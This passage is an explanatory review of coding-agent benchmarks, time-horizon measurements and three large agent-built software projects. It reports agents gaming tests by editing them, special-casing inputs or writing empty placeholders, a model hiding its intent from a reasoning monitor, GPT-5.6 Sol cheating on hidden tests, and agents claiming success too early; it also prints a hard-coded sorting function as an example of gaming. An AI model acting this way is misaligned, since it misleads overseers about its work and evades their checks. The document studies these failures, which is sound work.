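Song and colleagues also found that, early in the reward training, the agent sometimes kept writing and changing its own tests without submitting anything. About 20% of runs hit a limit this way, although 24.3% of the cut-off runs had already fixed the bug. The team attributes this behavior to a lack of confidence and to tests that were stricter than necessary. They changed the scaffold to report the number of turns left after every action and to submit whatever the agent had when time ran out, with half the usual reward if that patch was correct.

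### Requirements that arrive later

On SWE-bench Verified, an agent finishes with a program as soon as it has fixed one issue, so it rarely has to deal with the consequences of its own design decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle those consequences, using 36 problems divided into three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. The agent writes a program for the first stage, then has to extend its own code each time a new requirement arrives. It keeps the files but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, which leaves the internal design to the agent.

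One problem starts with a tool for searching Python files. The next stage adds JavaScript and C++, later stages add searches by code structure and automatic fixes, and the last adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes its first version around Python has to rewrite much of it twice, while one that separates the search from the details of each language can add the rest fairly easily. The consequences of a poor design appear only when the next requirement arrives, so this problem tests lookahead more directly than bug fixing does.

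None of the 15 models completed any problem without a mistake. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 29 stages (14.8%). It did better on easier measures, passing all the tests of new behaviour at 28.1% of the stages and the tests of core behaviour at 66.8%. Across the models, the pass rate on core behaviour fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of the problems. Orlanski and colleagues mention a similar decline in another benchmark, EvoClaw, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38% as agents built on their own code over a series of milestones.

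The strict scores exaggerate the effect of poor design. Each stage repeats the tests from earlier stages, so one small mistake in the second stage can make every later stage fail. The agents also never see the tests or their results, so they can't use a failed test to find and fix the mistake. The benchmark therefore measures how agents perform with neither complete requirements nor test feedback, and doesn't measure how far good tests could make up for a lack of lookahead.

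The code itself provides other evidence. Orlanski and colleagues measured how much of a program's complexity is in its most complex functions. They weighted each function by its number of independent paths times the square root of its number of lines, then calculated the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, a function with 20 paths and 100 lines weighs 200. If the rest of the program consists of ten functions with two paths and 16 lines each, they weigh 80 together, and the share is 200/280, or 0.71.

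This share rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the 473 Python projects whose histories were measured. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the latest versions of those projects. In one eight-stage problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, with nearly identical code for each of seven options. The agents seem to have kept adding to whatever function already handled the task, much as a reactive agent would. But the Python projects differ from the benchmark's problems in size and purpose, so the comparison with human-written code is only rough.

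The standard prompt asked only for a solution to the current stage, so an agent that left no room for more languages may have been able to anticipate them but seen no reason to. Later stages might also be harder for any programmer, even with good earlier code. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the agent's code with a well-designed version halfway through and checking whether the agent's later results improve.

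Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that made agents write a plan before any code. With GPT 5.5, the share of complexity in tangled functions fell from 0.49 to 0.29, and the pass rate on core behaviour stayed about the same. But the number of stages where the model passed every test fell from 29 to 16, and two other models also did worse on that measure. The agents could plan only for what they knew or guessed, and nobody had given them the list of likely changes that Parnas and Clements wanted human developers to have before starting.

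## What SWE-bench and measures of task length show

SWE-bench takes its tasks from real software. Unlike SlopCodeBench, it ends each task after one change to code that other people designed, so a high score is weaker evidence of planning than the use of real software might suggest.

### How a repair becomes a benchmark task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept requests that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and kept only the requests where at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

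The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it was before the repair, but not the new tests. It submits a patch, and a program applies it and runs the tests. The patch doesn't have to resemble the developers' own, but the issue counts as resolved only if every test passes. These include a median of 51 tests per issue that check whether older features still work.

In the mug shop, "dollar invoices are 20% too high" would make a good task. The request to accept dollars and the later report of a wrong refund would be two separate tasks, perhaps given to different agents. An agent that forgot to store the currency in the first task could still pass it, because the developers wrote the tests for that task before anyone noticed the refund problem.

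The projects in SWE-bench average 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. The developers' repairs changed an average of 1.7 files, 3 functions and 32.8 lines, or less than 0.01% of the lines in a project. A few very large repairs, including one that changed 5,888 lines, raise the average number of lines changed.

OpenAI and the benchmark's creators later selected the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. According to *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024), they did so because some of the original tasks had overly specific tests, vague descriptions or a complicated set-up. Of the 500 issues, 455 are rated as taking under an hour, so an agent could fail every longer task and still score 91%.

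A task of this size can show whether an agent finds a bug, tests its guesses and checks that its fix doesn't break other code, but it reveals little about sustained planning.

Much simpler tests seem to rank models similarly. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Brown, Du Toit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between SWE-bench scores and a simple test of adaptability based on developmental psychology. The result is preliminary, and stronger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the correlation doesn't show that the two tests measure the same ability. But it means a large difference in SWE-bench scores needn't come from a difference in long-range planning.

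### Rising scores and faulty tests

In 2023, Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the full SWE-bench, the best result among the models Jimenez and colleagues tested. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had resolved 97.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The conditions were very different, since Claude 2 had to write each patch in one answer from files a keyword search had selected. Even with exactly the files the developers had edited, it resolved only 4.8%, so finding the right files was only part of its difficulty.

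In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. In July, it also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro.

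Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. If its run used the tests that OpenAI audited, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have made the same choices as the developers because those choices were conventional, or remembered their code, which takes no planning.

In research by METR, human maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench patches that passed the tests, because of poor code quality and broken conventions. Tests can miss such faults, as Naur observed.

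### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, these people have up to eight hours and earn extra for speed or success. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.

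AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve that relates each model's success to task length. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

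METR (2026) points out that the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. If a model improves only on very long tasks, the whole curve gets flatter. The model's 80% horizon can then fall even though it does no worse on short tasks.

The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly two hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In a revision called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 109 days under the previous set of tasks. The revision also raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed.

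Estimates of the longest time horizons depend on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the models it discusses, most of them in security and machine learning, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol also complicated METR's evaluation of that model.

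In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a work week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, and METR estimated how long the added tasks would take people, so the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is safer to rely on.

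### What can lengthen a horizon

A 12-hour job will usually involve failed commands, wrong guesses and misleading error messages. An agent that often finishes such jobs has to keep working toward the same target despite these setbacks, so a longer time horizon is evidence of goal-directed behaviour in Soares's sense. It is much weaker evidence of lookahead, because making fewer mistakes per step would also lengthen the horizon.

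In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show that if each step succeeds with the same probability p and the model never corrects an error, it can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At a 50% success rate, this is about 69 steps if p is 99% and 138 if p is 99.5%. Falling error rates could therefore double horizons every 89 days without any improvement in planning.

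Knowledge can have a similar effect. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer takes, and that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If a person spends three hours of a four-hour task learning an unfamiliar library, a model that learned the library in training has much less left to do.

### Giving the model the plan

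Sinha and colleagues also tested the models on a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned every word a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the correct totals after those two words are 12 and then −18. The researchers supplied both the plan, as a sequence of words, and the knowledge, in the dictionary, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

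The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason in writing. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would have completed 86% of them without a mistake. Larger models went more turns before making a mistake, even though the task needed no extra knowledge.

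Accuracy fell during the runs, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. To test this, the researchers rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The models still made more new errors when the history contained more errors. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with a corrected history, but also got worse as the researchers added mistakes.

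Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue an existing pattern, or that removing the reasoning from earlier turns let them handle each turn separately. Removing the earlier history also helped models that didn't reason. Huntley's loop might benefit in the same way because it starts a new conversation on every pass, though the experiment didn't involve code.

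Written reasoning also let models carry out more steps in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With it, the team found the largest number of additions that each model could complete with at least 80% accuracy:

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These differences can't come from choosing better plans, because every model had the same complete plan. Similarly, a coding agent that reasons at length before each command may do so mainly to keep track of its work, as Mouseli and Moayedi's file-moving agents did.

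The experiment shows that better execution can greatly increase the length of tasks a model can complete, but it does not show that better execution explains METR's trend. When adding numbers, a model doesn't face obstacles, choose between actions or repair earlier mistakes, and a single error ends a successful run. Sinha and colleagues describe improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. The models in the experiment are from 2025.

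An experiment could give coding agents software jobs of different lengths, once with only the request and once with an expert's plan of what to change and in what order. Fitting a separate time horizon to each condition would show how much the plan helped. If the plan raised the horizon from two hours to ten, the agents' main weakness would be deciding what to do. If the two horizons were about the same, either the agents could already plan well enough for those jobs, or their execution failed before the plan made a difference.

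### Success rates on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI measures how well its agents do the work its researchers give them. Many of these tasks involve software, but most weren't designed to be easy to score. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, between March and October 2026 the estimated share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report needed at least one human intervention.

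Success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents succeeded at 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, and lists experiment planning and software quality among their weaknesses.

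If the two groups of tasks take three and six hours on average, a constant failure rate would mean that 46% success on the shorter tasks implies 21% on the longer ones, but the agents succeeded on 35%. Accumulating errors therefore can't fully explain their failures, unless researchers delegate only the more straightforward long tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press account, reports OpenAI's caution that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved, which could make the rise since March look larger or smaller than it was.

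A curve of METR's form through the same two points has a 50% horizon of about 2.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Naam calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, and concludes that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in practice.

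Some of that difference comes from measuring task length by how long people take, because OpenAI's researchers know their own systems and would finish the work faster than the outsiders METR timed. Even if they were ten times faster, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. Real requests are often unclear and have fewer automatic checks than benchmark tasks.

### Long tasks without an automatic check

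METR found that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work as a whole rather than with an algorithm. Its November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

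A trajectory can show whether poor planning caused these failures, while final scores can't. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two such runs in detail. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars for models and computing to answer the main question of an unpublished AI paper. The papers' original authors rejected both results.

Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. Many of the problems that the human reviewers later found had already appeared in the agents' own AI reviews, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent.

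Two runs can't establish how often this happens, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. But the failures are relevant to Soares's argument, because the agents had the time, money and criticism they needed to recover. They lowered their aims instead, which is the opposite of reaching the same outcome despite obstacles. A failing test might have kept them working towards the original target, but nobody had a test for whether they had answered the research question well.

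## Three large agent-built programs and who supplied the planning

Unlike those research agents, the agents in three 2026 software projects could check at least part of their work automatically. They worked for days or weeks on much larger jobs. Agents at Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, wrote a web browser (Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*). Agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler for the language C (Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*). In the third project, agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser, from the language Zig into Rust (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Sumner created Bun, which Anthropic bought in December 2025.

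| | Browser | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Reported in January | Reported in February | Carried out in May, reported in July |
| Size | Over 1 million lines | 100,000 lines | 535,496 lines of Zig to translate, excluding comments |
| Duration | About a week for the main run | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Agents at once | About 2,000 at the peak | 16 | About 64 at the peak |
| Cost | Not stated | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 at the prices outside customers pay |

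All three engineers work for companies that sell coding agents, so outside checks of their results are important.

### Cursor's browser: equals, then planners and workers

Lin began with a single agent. According to his later report, *Towards self-driving codebases*, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan for a browser engine and then kept telling it to continue. The agent lost track of its work and often announced success far too early. He then had an agent work out which parts of the job depended on which, and manually started other agents on those parts. They got more done, but the results were not much better, partly because the agents couldn't communicate.

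When the team moved to larger groups, it gave all the agents equal status. Each agent read a shared file, claimed a task and recorded its progress there. It had to lock the file while writing so that two agents wouldn't claim the same task. Agents held the lock too long, failed to release it, or wrote without it. Twenty agents got about as much done as one to three would have. The team tried a version without locks, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In the mug shop example, twenty agents would tidy up the price formatting while none of them worked on the orders table.

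The team then gave the agents separate roles: a planner set out the whole approach, an executor handed tasks to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round had to wait for its slowest worker, and a plan made entirely at the start couldn't account for new problems. The team next combined planning and execution in one agent, but it had so many duties that it sometimes stopped other agents, did their work itself or claimed too early that it had finished.

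In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for but writes no code. It creates tasks and can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which can divide its part further. Each worker completes one task on its own copy of the code, then sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the task. The planner uses these reports to decide what to do next. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) shows one such group after 46 hours of work on page styling, with nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished.

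These planners chose tasks for the sake of a later result, so this is the clearest case of planning by a model in the three projects. The comparison between designs is weaker evidence that the roles were necessary, because the team also changed models and prompts during the project. It also reports how much work some of the designs got through, but not how good a browser each one produced. The team assigned the roles itself, after agents with equal status had failed to organise themselves. Lin nonetheless suggests that the structure might be "emergent behavior", because nobody had explicitly trained the models to work this way.

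### What Cursor's engineers still decided

The engineers could stop a run but not steer it. Between runs, they rewrote the instructions. An early version told the agents to implement the web standards, and they spent time on features that few pages use. The agents also neglected speed until the engineers explicitly asked for it and enforced time limits.

The agents made many other choices themselves. One agent turned JavaScript off because the browser's own JavaScript engine wasn't ready. Another brought in an outside engine because other agents were still building the browser's own. Agents also used an existing library for page layout, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch. Lin had not told them which parts to write themselves, but a later set of instructions did.

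The first version, which didn't need to support JavaScript, had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser. Lin calls this a failure of the initial specification. The agents on SlopCodeBench had a similar problem when new requirements arrived, so the planners may have been good at dividing up the stated job without preparing for the next one. In a later run, the system as a whole showed goal-directed behaviour. The agents reorganised the code into many separate packages, which left it badly broken at first, but within a few days they had brought it back towards working order.

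Two days after Cursor's announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the published code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the latest 100 commits (saved changes) compiled cleanly. Lin says the team deliberately tolerated small errors because requiring every commit to be correct had brought the system to a halt. He reports a low, steady error rate and recommends a separate clean-up before release.

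At the peak rate of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits represent six minutes of work, so this check could have covered only a brief period when the code was broken. But Cursor hadn't identified any version that did compile, which would have been easy if one existed. By 23 January, Lin could demonstrate the browser loading pages from GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN, slowly and without JavaScript. That is a real result, but it falls well short of what Cursor's chief executive had suggested. *Cursor is better at marketing than coding* quotes the chief executive as announcing more than 3 million lines of code and a custom JavaScript engine.

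### A compiler team without a planner

None of Carlini's 16 agents directed the others, either. Each ran in a loop like Huntley's, and together they ran nearly 2,000 sessions. An agent claimed a task by creating a text file named after the task. If another agent had already claimed it, the version control software made the second agent choose a different one. Carlini doesn't report the trouble with locks that Cursor had, perhaps because his agents didn't all have to wait for the same file.

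In most cases an agent took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. This worked well at first because the test suite also served as a list of tasks. With hundreds of independent tests failing, each agent could work on a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was a single huge task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that could be trusted to compile the kernel correctly:

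1. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files.
3. If it failed, the test program could compile some of the selected files with GCC instead and try again.

The search resembles bisection, but looks for a faulty file instead of a faulty change. Different agents could then fix bugs in different files. Some pairs of files failed only in combination, and finding those took a further search. So it was Carlini who divided up the work when the agents couldn't, a job that Cursor gave to its planners.

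He also wrote the specification, which called for a compiler with no dependencies that could build Linux and support several kinds of processor. It fixed some of the internal design, but the agents worked out the details. He assigned some agents to special roles, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Near the end, new features began to break old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks.

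The finished compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game *Doom*. It relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own output for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC compiles with all optimisations off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the limitations, but new features and repairs frequently broke what already worked.

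*The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a review by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift. Lattner was generally impressed, and argued that design and stewardship matter more when AI automates implementation. Gorman is much harsher, writing that neither the browser nor the compiler worked. That is a fair criticism of the browser code Cursor first published, but not of a compiler that builds Linux. However, Carlini's difficulties near the end partly support Gorman's broader doubts about long unsupervised runs.

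### The Bun port

Sumner wanted a mechanical translation of Bun that kept its architecture and behaviour, so most of the design already existed. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude recorded the results in a porting guide. Agents then traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust programs have to make explicit, and put their conclusions in a second file. Sumner read through both files.

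He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another applied their corrections. At the peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. Later loops fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got simple commands to run, and finally worked through the failing tests.

There were about 50 of these loops, called dynamic workflows in Claude Code. They resembled fixed pipelines with agents working inside each step. Claude wrote and edited the workflows at Sumner's request, so it did some of the planning. But Sumner decided to translate everything at once, set the order of the stages, and monitored the work for most of the 11 days.

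Several of Sumner's interventions were essential. Soon after the full translation started, agents working in the same folder began hiding or erasing one another's changes, so he had Claude forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) describes the procedure as engineering with AI as a multiplier.

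Bun's existing tests were written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so they could run on either version of the program. On one Linux system, there were 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, and says nobody skipped or deleted any.

The tests still missed some bugs, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, an assertion in the Zig code (a statement that checks whether something is true) also added a file to a list. The Rust version looked almost the same, but Rust removes that kind of assertion from release builds, so the released program never added the file. Avoiding this mistake takes detailed knowledge of both languages but very little planning.

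Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million lines of unreviewed code when it had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. He also argues that the team could have made some of the improvements without changing languages. The regressions show that he is right to doubt the tests. "Unreviewed" is too strong, since AI reviewers checked the changes and Sumner read much of the code, but no person read all of it.

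Rust can rule out some of the memory errors that the tests missed, except in code that programmers mark as unsafe. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 unsafe sites a week after the merge. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) also summarises a report that one function let supposedly safe code refer to memory that was no longer valid.

Users' experience so far has been good. Prisma, a company that runs Bun for its customers, repeated a test that had exposed a memory leak. The old version's memory use passed 900 mebibytes after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's stayed near 118 mebibytes for 4,096 rounds. In *9 posts tagged “bun”*, Willison (2026) reports finding the Rust version in his copy of Claude Code a month before Bun's first stable release in Rust.

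### Where the planning came from

| | Browser | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Lin's instructions and published web standards | Carlini's requirements and parts of the design | The Zig program and the porting guide |
| Who split the work | Planner agents | The agents, using failing tests, then Carlini for the kernel | Sumner and Claude, mostly by file, package or test |
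| Test of correctness | Rust's compiler, web standards and reference screenshots | Test suites, real programs and GCC | The Zig code, Rust's compiler, AI reviewers and Bun's tests |
| Human intervention | New instructions between runs | New tests and stricter checks | Frequent changes to the workflows |
| Left to the agents | Tasks, architecture and most choices of library | Order of work and most of the design | Translation and repair of each piece |

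Agents porting a program have a working version to copy. If they translated the mug shop into another language after it had started accepting dollars, they could copy the currency column from the old orders table without knowing anything about refunds. Carlini's agents had no program to translate, but GCC's behavior already defined what a compatible compiler should do with a piece of C code. The browser agents had detailed standards and existing browsers to imitate, but they had no comparable test suite and had to work out much more about what to build next.

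Willison quotes the programmer Paul Dix, who thinks people undersell the Bun port when they say it was simple because there was an original to compare against. Dix argues that AI can produce highly complex software if people can "build a verification system and give proper direction". This is a good defence of the achievement, but both conditions can involve a lot of planning.

The browser project left the most planning to agents and produced the least finished program. The projects also differed in difficulty, purpose and model, so this comparison doesn't show that agents plan badly. Lin never intended the browser for everyday use, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a newer model than Lin's. None of the reports gives the total hours people spent, so the amount of human planning each system saved is unknown.

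### Why three successes can't show what is necessary

Showing that software of this size requires agents would take an attempt at the same job that failed because it didn't use them. These engineers published impressive results, and similar attempts that failed may never have become public. All three used agents that choose their own actions, but that could be because most ambitious projects now do. If nine in ten such projects used agents and agents made no difference to success, there would be a 73% chance that three randomly chosen successes all used them.

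Carlini's compiler shows that agents can write a 100,000-line program without one planning agent in charge, at least with good tests and a person ready to divide the hardest job. The project didn't test whether agents could do without planning altogether, because Carlini prompted each one to break the problem into small pieces and decide what to do next.

Carlini had also given the compiler project to earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world program, while Opus 4.6's compiler could build Linux. The newer model may have planned better, or it may have made fewer mistakes and recovered from more of them. The test harness may have improved too, since Carlini kept adding to it during the project.

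## Agents that pass the tests instead of doing the task

The agents on the Bun port that wrote empty placeholders met the requirement that the code compile, but they didn't do the work. In test gaming, an agent similarly makes the tests pass without producing the behaviour they are meant to check.

Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that sorts numbers and supplies three tests. [3, 1, 2] must become [1, 2, 3], [5, 4] must become [4, 5], and [1, 2] must stay the same. This Python function passes all three:

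```python
def sort_numbers(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if numbers == [5, 4]:
        return [4, 5]
    return numbers
```

It contains the expected answers but does no sorting. Given [9, 7], it returns [9, 7].

A wrong program can also pass by accident. For example, the agent might write a function that goes through the list once and swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order. It passes the same three tests, but it turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3]. This is an overfitted fix, a real attempt at the task that works on the tested cases and fails on others. An honest partial fix might sort whole numbers correctly but fail on lists with missing values, and the agent would say so. In deliberate gaming, the agent tries to pass the tests rather than do the task, and has reason to know that the program doesn't do the task.

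More tests would expose both the overfitted function and the gamed one, but someone would have to read the code or the trajectory to tell them apart, and that gets harder as programs grow. *SpecBench* (2026) has agents build complete systems of 1,500 to 110,000 lines and compares their results on visible and held-out tests. It calls the gap reward hacking, a broader term for scoring well in an unintended way, but attributes it to "feature isolation" rather than interference with the tests. In the mug shop, dollar discounts and dollar refunds might each pass their own tests while a refund on a discounted order pays out the wrong sum. Poor design could easily cause that without any gaming.

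### Tests that no correct program can pass

One way to identify gaming is to use tests that an agent can't pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing benchmark tasks to contradict the specification. One version changes the expected result of a single test, as if a test for the shop required two $15 mugs to cost $31. The other adds a contradictory copy of a test, as if the same order had to cost both $30 and $31.

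The team used 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest problems. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, the team discarded any altered tests that passed with the developers' own fix or with no fix. The agents could read and edit the tests and had several attempts. The team told them to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so an agent that followed these instructions would score zero.

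GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered test. More capable models generally passed more of these tasks, although the newer Claude models gamed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

The results with contradictory tests are the better evidence, because a requirement that one order cost two different amounts is much harder to misunderstand. If only one test is wrong, an agent might in good faith take it as a correction to a vague specification. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 made the code give priority to some outdated settings it was supposed to replace, and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

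The agents passed contradictory tests in four ways: they edited the tests, changed what counts as "equal", made a function count its calls and return a different result the second time, or wrote special cases for the tested inputs. GPT-5 and o3 each used every method in more than 14% of their passes. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of theirs.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran newer Claude models on the contest problems from the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8%, and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. Every pass came from a special case in the solution. Opus is a stronger model than Sonnet, so the pass rate doesn't simply rise with ability. The low rates may not carry over to larger jobs, because these are all short single-function problems, and GPT-5 had also gamed the tests much less on them than on SWE-bench.

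### Reasoning that states the intent

In early 2025, OpenAI researchers monitored the written reasoning of one of the company's most advanced models while it trained on coding tasks. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives an example in which the model wrote that the tests checked only one function and that a genuine solution would be hard. It then considered a "fudge" that would make the check always succeed, and made that edit. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models were often so open about such plans that they wrote "Let's hack".

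The researchers had GPT-4o look for gaming in the model's runs. During training, two methods of avoiding the tests had spread to nearly every task, and the team could later find them with a simple text search. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions.

In a separate experiment, the team trained a weaker model and lowered its reward whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to game the tests. It gamed them less than a model trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed nearly all the gaming that remained. In one run, the agent reasoned through several ordinary explanations for a failing test, then edited the test so that it checked nothing.

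OpenAI concludes that the model had learned to hide its intent. That may be right, but a model that games tests out of habit would look much the same, because it could keep doing so without writing down the plans that the penalty discourages. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also reports that agents submitted gamed code with reasoning that left out the gaming or presented it as legitimate. Stated intent is therefore good evidence that an agent gamed the tests on purpose, but the lack of it is only weak evidence that the agent didn't.

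### One model with three time horizons

Gaming can also change estimates of the length of tasks an agent can complete. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer.

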